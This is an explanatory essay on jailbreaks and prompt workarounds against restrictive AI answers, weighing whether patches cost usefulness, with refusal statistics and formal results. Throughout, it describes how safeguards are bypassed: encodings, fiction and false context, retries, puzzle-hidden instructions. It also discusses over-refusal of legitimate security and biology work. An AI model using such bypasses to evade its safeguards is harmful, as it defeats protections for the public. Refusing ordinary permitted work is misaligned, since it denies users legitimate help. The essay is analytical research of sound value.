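# Jailbreaks and prompt workarounds for restrictive AI answers, and whether patching them makes the tool less useful

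## Workarounds, patches and how lost usefulness is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer requests. Their developers add safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving certain answers, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. No safeguard is perfect, so some harmful requests get through and the model refuses some harmless ones. Users who get a refusal, or an answer too watered down to help, often change the prompt and try again. Any such change is a workaround. A jailbreak is an adversarial workaround, a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its safeguards are meant to block. When developers learn of a workaround, they often change the safeguards to block it. This change, called a patch, can also affect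 users who never tried a workaround.

A security engineer who means no harm may paste in part of their own company's code, ask whether an attacker could exploit it, and be refused. The request is hard to classify under the scheme Anthropic published in 2026 for the security safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. The scheme treats repairing an already identified flaw as benign. Looking for flaws that other tools could also find counts as low-risk dual use, meaning it can serve both harmless and harmful ends, and Anthropic allows many such requests but still blocks a large fraction. Looking for flaws that other widely available models would miss and writing code that exploits a flaw both count as high-risk, and Anthropic aims to block them. The engineer can't tell beforehand which category the request falls into, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find before it has been found.

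The engineer may reword the request to leave out the alarming terms, or explain that the code is their own and needs repair. They may present the problem as a scene in a novel, or copy a jailbreak from the internet. They may also take the code to another company's model, in which case the first tool's refusal statistics will count one refusal but not the lost customer. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

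### Why models refuse

A model's refusals can come from its training, its system prompt or a classifier. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* describes the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's replies and training then makes the preferred replies more likely, including refusals of dangerous requests. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users do not normally see it, though Anthropic publishes its own. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read prompts or answers and decide whether to block them. A blocked request can also be passed to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

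Learned refusal is a tendency and doesn't rely on a list of forbidden topics. The model uses the whole prompt to compute a probability for each possible next word, and training has shifted those probabilities towards refusal when a prompt resembles the dangerous ones in the training data. Resemblance depends partly on wording, so the model can refuse one prompt and answer another with the same meaning. The model also usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed on the next try.

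*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how wording affects refusals of requests from legitimate defensive security work. The safety-focused model in the comparison refused one request in five. Security-sensitive keywords nearly tripled the likelihood of a refusal, regardless of the defensive context. When the researchers rephrased prompts to remove claims of authorisation, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak, in which case engineers who honestly explain the purpose of a request may be refused more often than those who don't.

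A classifier also works by probabilities, but its developer can set its strictness more directly. In the simplest design, it scores each request for likely harm and blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, in which the classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and expected it to frustrate users.

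### Honest context, false context and jailbreaks

Honest clarification adds true information that the first prompt lacked. This is harder to handle when nobody can check the information, such as a user's true statement that a client has permitted an attack on the client's own network, because a false claim can be worded identically. Anthropic accepts that whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends only on who is doing it and under what authorisation. It nevertheless blocks the work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

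False context is information that the user knows to be untrue, such as an invented job. A hobbyist who examines a home router and claims to be a security researcher is a borderline case, because the title is exaggerated but the request is just as harmless without it. Fiction is harder to classify. A novelist who wants a scene about a break-in is giving honest context, but someone who wants working details and has no story to write is giving false context. If that person invented the story to extract details that the safeguards block, the request is a jailbreak.

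The engineer can also end up using a jailbreak. After several refusals, they might use a known technique to get their own code checked. Their prompt is built to defeat a safeguard, but the answer harms nobody. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor when it unblocks only requests in the safety margin or ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them with a single technique. Most of what a minor jailbreak unblocks is probably harmless, so patching it prevents little harm and may block a good deal of ordinary work. Patching a universal jailbreak can justify a much larger loss of usefulness.

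### Where a patch can go

Developers have at least six places to make the change, and the choice affects who loses what.

- Retraining changes the model's own tendency to refuse. In the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. The lesson may spread to harmless prompts that look similar.
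- A changed instruction in the system prompt is quicker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes weaker responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which the company largely dealt with by updating the instructions in its chat application while it worked on a fix in training for future models.
- A new or stricter classifier leaves the model itself untouched. After researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and also flags more harmless coding requests.
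- A usage limit caps the number of attempts or the length of a conversation. It works against routes that need persistence: in one of Anthropic's own tests an automated attacker had 400 turns, and restarted or rewound the conversation whenever it hit a block. Anyone with a long and innocent conversation runs into the same cap.
- A different form of answer replaces the refusal with something less, such as a general explanation without working details, or a fallback.
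- An access rule decides who may use a capability at all. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of a successor model in September 2026, offers looser safeguards to verified security and life-science professionals. It also closes a conversation-editing feature to new developer accounts, because others had used it to copy the model's abilities. The company expects the change to affect a small number of customers' custom integrations once it extends to all accounts.

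### What to count

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests by any safeguard, measured across a set of such requests. The measurement depends heavily on the set, and researchers have built some sets entirely from harmless questions that sound dangerous.

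Developers do not always count false positives in this way. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". This definition doesn't count harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose, although the engineer with the refused code sees no difference. Anthropic reports that the newest security safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because Fable 5.1 may now search for software vulnerabilities. Some of the gain therefore came from a change in what the company permits, and at most the rest came from a classifier that tells requests apart better. Both help the engineer, but only a more accurate classifier restores harmless use without also opening something to attackers.

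The attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts in a test that obtain the forbidden answer, measures how much protection a patch provides. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, it fell from 86% with Claude's training alone to 4.4% with classifiers added, though this result may not hold for new attacks. The rate also doesn't measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, treated effort as the real question in remarks quoted by Communications of the ACM, because many people will not bother with a jailbreak that takes enough work.

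Task scores measure how a safeguard affects whole pieces of work. The best comparison keeps the model fixed and varies only the safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* isolates the effect of a single patch by comparing the original Fable 5's scores before and after its new classifier was added.

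Where only one version is available, testers can score the same run twice, once accepting fallback answers and once counting them as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports both scores for Fable 5 from the testing firm Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% without. Its score on the firm's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A reader who saw only the index would miss the safeguard's large effect on science questions.

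The gap between two such scores also depends on how good the fallback is. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), 23 of 267 tasks on an older version of Terminal-Bench needed help from a fallback model. Counting them as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, a difference of 16 tasks, so the weaker models had completed about 16 of the 23. Anthropic's own apps switch to a fallback model automatically, but software that uses Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal unless its developer has turned fallback on.

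Patches can also add delay and computation. Anthropic's first classifier system needed 23% more computation, which limited its practical use, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor adds about 1%. Users can also lose work. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, a test by the biology-software company LatchBio, found that on most of its task sets, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill. A count of refusals does not distinguish these late refusals from immediate ones.

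### Why the same safeguard can seem rare or constant

Published rates for the original Fable 5 at its launch range from under 5% to nearly 100%. They could all be correct, because each uses a different denominator. The company counted sessions in ordinary use, while Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, counted tasks in an index that includes many science questions.

| Source | What it counted | Share with a refusal or fallback |
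|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | sessions in ordinary use | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | tasks in its Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | long tasks in the test Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | biology and cybersecurity questions put by Vals AI | nearly 100% |

A developer can truthfully report that a safeguard blocks very few requests even when most regular users have grounds to complain about being blocked. If a safeguard blocks a share p of requests, independently of one another, the share of sessions with at least one block is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of requests in a session. If p is 0.1% and each session has 50 requests, about 5% of sessions contain a block. A user who has 20 such sessions in a month sends 1,000 requests, and about 63% of such users are blocked at least once.

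In practice, blocks are not independent. They repeatedly affect people whose work resembles what the safeguard is meant to detect, and an average over all users hides this. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief, a trade publication, found that terms central to routine defensive work set off Fable 5's fallback far more often than the "roughly 5% false-positive rate" that the practitioner attributed to Anthropic. Anthropic's figure was actually the share of all users' sessions in which the safeguards triggered, rightly or wrongly, not a false-positive rate, and it is compatible with the practitioner's experience.

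A safeguard can also affect a smaller share of users than the formula predicts if its triggers are concentrated among a few of them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, discusses a safeguard that triggered in 0.03% of queries and in only 0.1% of organisations. Organisations send many queries each, so random triggers would have reached far more of them. The commentary adds that many more organisations may worry that the safeguard has affected their answers than ever trigger it, and that people who are nervous about a tool use it less. No trigger rate includes this lost use.

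### The claim and the four questions

The claim to test is that every patch against a workaround makes the tool less useful. Usefulness means how many harmless requests get a full answer, and how good, fast and cheap that answer is. The argument for the claim is that harmless and harmful requests often look alike, so a patch that blocks harmful ones also blocks some harmless ones. A single patch with no loss of harmless use would refute the claim, but it could still be true that patches usually make the tool less useful for a while.

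Four questions make the claim checkable in a given case:

1. Which route was open? A route that almost nobody used for harmless purposes costs little to close.
2. What did the patch change? Developers often release a new model and new safeguards together, and a worse answer may then have nothing to do with the patch.
3. What harmless use did people lose, and which people lost it?
4. Did they get it back later, and by what means?

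Whether patching makes a tool less useful rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it, and cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. People with questions about lab results or symptoms regained most of the access they had lost under the launch safeguards. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still got the weaker model.

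## The argument that every patch costs usefulness

The argument for the claim has four steps:

1. Harmless requests also use the route that the patch closes.
2. The safeguard can't distinguish them from harmful requests with the information it has.
3. Closing the route therefore blocks harmless requests.
4. Every blocked harmless request is lost usefulness.

All four steps hold for the security engineer's refused request, because an attacker could send the same request word for word. But the claim is about every patch, and each step fails for some of them.

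### Routes with no ordinary use

Some jailbreaks contain a string of characters, found by automated search, that means nothing to a reader. Nobody needs such strings for ordinary work, so a patch that blocked only them would not make the tool less useful to harmless users.

It is difficult to block machine-generated attacks without also blocking harmless requests. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The attacks contained meaningless strings, which have high perplexity, and the filter caught practically all of the attacks on five models. But the basic version also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average. A version that checks short stretches of text separately flagged about 9%, ranging from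 2% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one harmless request in ten untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

No harmless users took the route, but the detector flagged harmless text because it looked improbable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics can all look improbable.

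A more specific detector does better. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects prompts disguised with ciphers and other encodings by measuring their average number of characters per token. Common words often form a single token, while encoded text breaks into many short ones. In one example, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in English and 294 after a simple cipher. A threshold on this average separated encoded prompts from ordinary English ones with over 99% accuracy. The measure worked much less well on Chinese and Arabic, which the researchers handled by adding a second tokenizer. Even a perfect detector of encoding would flag legitimate uses, such as a programmer pasting in encoded data.

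These patches reduce usefulness very little, but they protect against little else. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) applied a perplexity filter to 3,000 records of jailbreaks written in fluent language. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 successful jailbreaks got through. A patch against fluent jailbreaks has to work on ordinary language, where harmless requests are much more likely to resemble jailbreaks.

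### What else the safeguard could know

A researcher developing a vaccine and a person trying to make a virus more dangerous may both ask which parts of the virus human antibodies recognise. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that whether such a question is harmful depends on who asks it and why. A classifier that reads only the question can't determine either, however good it is, and an unverified explanation from the user helps little.

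A classifier that reads the answer has more information. It can let the engineer's request through if the model has written a repair, and block it if the model has written a working attack. The rest of the conversation can also help by showing where a series of questions is heading, but an attacker can spread the questions over several conversations.

Wybitul proposes checking the user's identity or qualifications. An identity check, which costs under $2 per user, might be enough for moderately risky topics, while the riskiest would require something like a biosafety certificate. If a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, no user is worse off, because users can still accept the refusal or complete the check and get an answer.

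Verification does make a tool less useful when a developer uses it to close a route that was open to everyone. Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. The framework was an untested proposal, and it has other drawbacks: it links people's names to their questions, and it could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates.

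### Closing a route without refusing

A patch can also leave harmless users with a worse answer rather than no answer. Anthropic says on its support pages that most queries blocked on its Fable models may get a fallback answer. Some blocked queries, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer.

When safeguards divert a harmless user to a fallback model, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on the test Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss, but diverted users would still get much of the help they came for.

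In other ways the argument understates the loss, because it counts only blocked requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that defences can lower task performance as well as add computation. So a patch can make every answer a little worse even if it blocks no harmless requests. A block may also reduce safety. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give the hypothetical example of a security tool that withholds an unfamiliar approach someone needs to recognise a vulnerability. They don't show that any filter has done this.

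### Moving a threshold or improving a classifier

Suppose a tool receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. The developer wants to catch 99% of the harmful requests. It can make the existing classifier stricter, which raises the share of harmless requests blocked to 1%, or train a better one that keeps that share at 0.1%.

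| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 999 |
| Stricter threshold | 990 | 10 | 9,990 |
| Better classifier | 990 | 10 | 999 |

The stricter threshold blocks 90 more harmful requests and 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 100 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. The share of blocked requests that are harmful falls from nearly half to 9%.

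The cost is so high because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. The number of extra harmless requests blocked for each extra catch is

(rise in false positive rate ÷ rise in catch rate) × (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests),

which here is (0.9 ÷ 9) × 999, or about 100. If one request in 100 were harmful, the same change would block about 10 harmless requests per catch. If one in 100,000 were harmful, it would block about 10,000. The same patch can therefore be cheap on a service that attracts many attackers and very expensive on one that attracts few.

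Whether 100 is too many depends on the harm the stricter threshold prevents. That number may be acceptable for preventing help with a biological weapon, but hardly for preventing an offensive joke. The figure of 90 also understates how much the stricter threshold helps against persistent attackers. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once under the original classifier and a 10% chance under the stricter one.

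The better classifier gives the same protection and blocks no more harmless requests than before. Some users may still be worse off, since the 999 requests it blocks may not be the same 999. But total usefulness doesn't fall, provided the new classifier is no slower or more expensive to run. Retraining can bring such an improvement, as it did with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. But retraining takes time, so a developer in a hurry may lower the threshold first and improve the classifier later. Harmless users lose access until then.

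### What the formal results prove

Several mathematical results seem to support the claim more directly. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who ask for related, harmless-looking pieces of knowledge and work out the forbidden answer themselves, without ever asking for it. In their experiments, this approach extracted more forbidden knowledge than a common jailbreak method and set off filters less often.

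The researchers measure a leak by how much more confident the attacker becomes in the forbidden answer. If p₀ is the attacker's confidence before and p is the confidence after, the leak is p × log(p ÷ p₀). With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 50% is a leak of 0.35, and a rise from 25% to 90% is a leak of 1.15.

To guarantee safety, the developer must limit the expected leak from even the most revealing question. One way is to return the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is the permitted leak divided by the worst possible one. Glukhov and colleagues prove that this reduces the expected usefulness of an answer to a fraction t of its original value. If the worst question leaks 1 unit and the limit is 0.2, the tool answers one request in five on average. If an attacker can ask ten questions, and no answer makes another more revealing, keeping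 the total leak within 0.2 means lowering the limit per question to 0.02, so the tool answers only one request in fifty.

A further theorem shows that any mechanism guaranteeing such a limit also caps how much a harmless user can learn, and that the cap is low when the user's question is close to a forbidden one. A virologist could therefore lose a lot of useful information, while someone asking about tax law might lose none.

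The proofs assume that the developer can specify the forbidden knowledge and what attackers already know. They also assume that the mechanism responds only to the question and the model's answer, so they don't cover a tool that checks who is asking. More importantly, ordinary patches don't guarantee any limit on leaks. The theorem caps the usefulness of tools that guarantee such a limit. A tool without that guarantee may be both less safe and less useful than it could be, in which case a patch can improve safety without reducing usefulness.

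*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter much faster than the model it protects can't distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to solve. An attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices that produce an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the instruction, but the filter doesn't. If the filter lets harmless prompts through, it must let the disguised ones through at almost the same rate.

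The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter uses much less computation than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the second condition means that the model gets t steps and the filter only t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is one half and the model gets a million steps, the filter gets a thousand. This second condition is realistic, since developers want filters to be quick and cheap.

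The model is less realistic, because the researchers construct one that looks for hidden puzzles and carries out what it finds. They accept that this behaviour may seem contrived, but in the version published as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body can't inspect a company's model, so its filter would have to work for every possible model. They also prove a similar result for filters that read answers, even when the filter is more powerful than the model. That proof again uses a specially constructed model, and also a measure of harm constructed for the purpose.

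These theorems show that for some models, no filter of this kind can stop every attack without also blocking harmless use. A patch only has to recognise one known workaround, and the theorems don't rule out doing that without blocking harmless use. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) derive a trade-off for safeguards trained into the model itself. It holds under certain conditions, and it also concerns removing a general weakness.

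Amer and colleagues come closest to proving that a filter must block some harmless answers. They consider a model that can produce any text. A filter can block all of its forbidden answers and none of its permitted ones only if some algorithm can always determine whether an answer breaks the rules. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against programs that do something harmful when run. Under that rule, any filter that blocks all forbidden answers also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

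But users may never ask for any of those infinitely many answers. The same paper proves that, for any rule and any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden answer and almost never blocks a permitted one. No general method exists for finding such filters, so the proof doesn't help developers build one, but it shows that the unavoidable errors can be too rare for users to notice.

### When a safeguard makes a release possible

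The argument depends on comparing a tool before and after a patch, but sometimes the alternative to a restricted model is no model at all. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos to the general public because of its hacking ability. The company hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and in June it released Fable 5 with very strict ones. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries, which it said allowed it to offer the model to people in other fields.

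On this view, the safeguards increased usefulness overall. Users whose requests triggered them got an answer from Opus 4.8, which they could have used anyway, and everyone else got the stronger Fable 5. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks by itself, while Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered.

This counter-argument depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's claim that it would have withheld the model, and they can't tell whether looser safeguards would have been enough. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly as well as safely, so some requests were blocked because the model launched earlier.

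It also works better for safeguards present at launch than for later patches. If a developer would have kept a model available without the patch, the patched model should be compared with the model as it was the day before. A programmer who got an answer from Fable 5 before the patch and gets one from Opus 4.8 after it has lost something, even if they are better off in both cases than they would have been without the release.

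## What prompt tricks and jailbreaks do to the quality of an answer

When a developer closes a workaround, harmless users lose only the help they can't get another way. They lose little if the workaround mostly produced wrong answers, but may lose a lot if it produced good ones. How much they lose therefore depends on which workarounds people use and how good the resulting answers are.

### What people do after a refusal

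Refusals are rare in ordinary chatbot use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) studied two public collections of chats and found refusals in about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and fewer than 1% in WildChat. Retries are far more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat were retries of an earlier request with some feedback, and another 4.8% were retries without any. There were too few refusals to account for all these retries, so most of these people must have been unhappy with an answer.

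Chat logs can't show how many people give up after a refusal. As *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out, a person may end a conversation because they got what they wanted or because they lost hope of getting it. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) instead report survey answers from 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. About 58% of those who answered the question said they had never been refused. Of the 351 who had, 231 had tried at least once to get the answer anyway.

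About half of those 231 people wanted specific information. Similar numbers were exploring the chatbot's limits or amusing themselves, and many gave more than one reason. One was writing a book with a gory scene in it, and another knew that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert call all these attempts jailbreaking, but someone who had honestly explained their request could also have answered yes to their question. They asked whether people had ever tried, so the result doesn't mean that users contest two-thirds of all refusals.

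After a refusal, some people send the same prompt again. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The models refused about 23% of explicit requests and 1.9% of the others. After a model refused a sensitive request, the user's next prompt repeated the same text within two hours 17% of the time, compared with 8% after the model answered. For the average user, about 36% of these repeats got past the refusal. Among people who tried both a new conversation and the old one, repeats worked 28% of the time in the new one and 7% in the old one, where the earlier refusal was still part of the model's input.

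Users in these logs rarely wrote jailbreaks in response to the model refusing the same request. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped successive versions of each story prompt and found that 83.1% of the first jailbreaks came in the opening version. These users may still have learned from refusals of earlier stories, which the grouping would not show. Refusals also weren't the main reason people kept rewriting explicit stories. Even where the model never refused, the same users wrote about 1.5 times as many versions of explicit stories as of other stories.

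How a model refuses strongly affects what users think of it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people a harmless or malicious motive for each question and collected 3,840 ratings of the replies. People liked full answers best and flat refusals least. A partial answer, which gave general information without usable details, lowered ratings of helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal. The assigned motive made almost no difference. Models seldom gave partial answers on their own. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 models and found that most justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user.

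Explaining a refusal helps less when refusals are frequent. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 replies each and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The refusals cited missing or conflicting information, not safety. An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2. A short explanation raised this to 1.9 when two of the 18 replies were refusals, but only to 1.4 when four were, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

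The participants also preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones. People may therefore value a workaround because it gets them an answer, even a bad one.

People who use chatbots for mental health support may have more at stake. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals to rate example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1, so neither group found the refusals clearly harmful or helpful overall. Together, the two groups rated the refusals' long-term effects better than their immediate ones. The sample was small, and most of the examples came from accounts of bad experiences.

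### Politeness, threats, tips and assigned roles

Many popular prompt tricks aim to improve an answer that the model is already willing to give. Researchers at the Wharton School tested several of them in a series of reports. For *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times with every version of the prompt. Saying "please" helped on some questions and hurt on others, but made little difference over the whole set.

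Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had remarked that models tend to do better when threatened. In *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Meincke and colleagues tested both threats and offers of payment, and found that neither generally had a significant effect on average accuracy. On individual questions, accuracy rose or fell by as much as about 35 percentage points, but nobody could predict which it would do.

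Some of those swings are probably chance. The researchers ran each question 25 times per prompt. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 runs with the same prompt will differ by at least nine correct answers, or 36 percentage points, about once in 65 comparisons. A test with hundreds of comparisons can easily produce a few such gaps. A user who tries a threat once and gets a better answer has much weaker evidence than a comparison of two 25-run batches provides.

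Assigning a model a role worked no better. In *Prompting Science Report 4* (2025), Basil, Shapiro and colleagues told six models to answer as an expert in the question's subject. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash became significantly more accurate. Telling a model to answer as someone with little knowledge, such as a young child, often made it less accurate.

These were multiple-choice tests of accuracy on old models. They don't show whether a role improves the style of a letter or a story, or whether it makes a model more willing to answer. Role-play could spread as a jailbreak because a role can make a model more willing to answer without making it more accurate. If a patch only made a model ignore threats and offers of payment, users would lose almost no accuracy on average.

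### How good jailbroken answers are

Early tests of jailbreaks mostly measured whether the model had stopped refusing, but a model can stop refusing and still write nonsense. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) therefore scored both whether the model answered and how good the answer was, and found that many jailbreaks were much weaker than their reported success rates suggested.

To test whether the jailbreaks themselves made answers worse, the researchers tried them on questions that the models would answer anyway. These were forbidden questions put to a model without safety training and harmless questions put to a model with it. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower the quality of answers in both settings. Prompts that disguised the question in an unusual encoding often produced particularly bad answers.

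Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more exactly. It's hard to grade an answer to a truly dangerous question, and few people are qualified to do it. The researchers instead took biology and mathematics questions with known answers and made models refuse them, either through an instruction or through further training. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the answers with those of the original model. They define the jailbreak tax as

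(original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ original accuracy.

Only prompts that got an answer count towards the jailbroken accuracy, so the tax measures bad answers and leaves out failed jailbreaks.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. One jailbreak, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, cut that score by about 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, including one that filled the prompt with examples of answered questions. How often a jailbreak worked was a poor guide to how good its answers were.

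For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's own safeguards. They reworded mathematics problems to mention crimes or weapons, which made the model refuse most of them. They compared its jailbroken answers with its answers to versions about unicorns and potions, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. One problem asked for the difference between two workers' earnings, paid in cargo. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms in the harmless version. When the cargo was contraband, the jailbroken model misapplied the pay rises and answered 7.

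Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, which suggested that the loss might persist as models improved. Later tests on Claude suggest instead that stronger models lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, with its thinking effort set to maximum, lost 7.7%. Under the strongest jailbreak in the study, Opus lost about 2%.

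The choice of jailbreaks may explain some of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which disguised the text with a cipher. A weak model may fail to decode the question, whereas a strong one can decode it and answer normally. The jailbreaks in *The Jailbreak Tax* relied less on decoding, so a larger model had less of an advantage.

Even Opus 4.6 did worse on some kinds of work when jailbroken. Across all the Claude models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% of its performance on average. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question, including giving the model an expert role, and kept the best result for each jailbreak.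 None of the ten was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. An ordinary user who doesn't know the right answer can't pick the best of ten, and so may lose more accuracy than these figures suggest.

The average, however, includes elaborate jailbreaks that few ordinary users would write. The loss generally grew with the amount of text a jailbreak added. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real users' jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, so these users may lose less than the average. But length can't fully explain the loss, since the jailbreak full of examples was long and caused almost no loss for Llama.

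### What users lose when a route closes

Suppose a jailbreak gets the security engineer an answer about their own code. The jailbreak's value is the quality of that answer minus the quality of the best answer they could get without it. If the jailbroken answer is right 8% of the time, the engineer loses almost nothing when the jailbreak is patched, and the patch may even help if they would have trusted the answer. If the jailbroken model keeps more than 90% of its accuracy and the only alternative is a refusal, the engineer loses nearly all of the tool's value for that request.

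When a patch blocks a jailbreak, switching to a weaker model reduces the loss but may not remove it. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model used normally, on all five sets of questions, so an engineer who has to make that switch can get worse answers.

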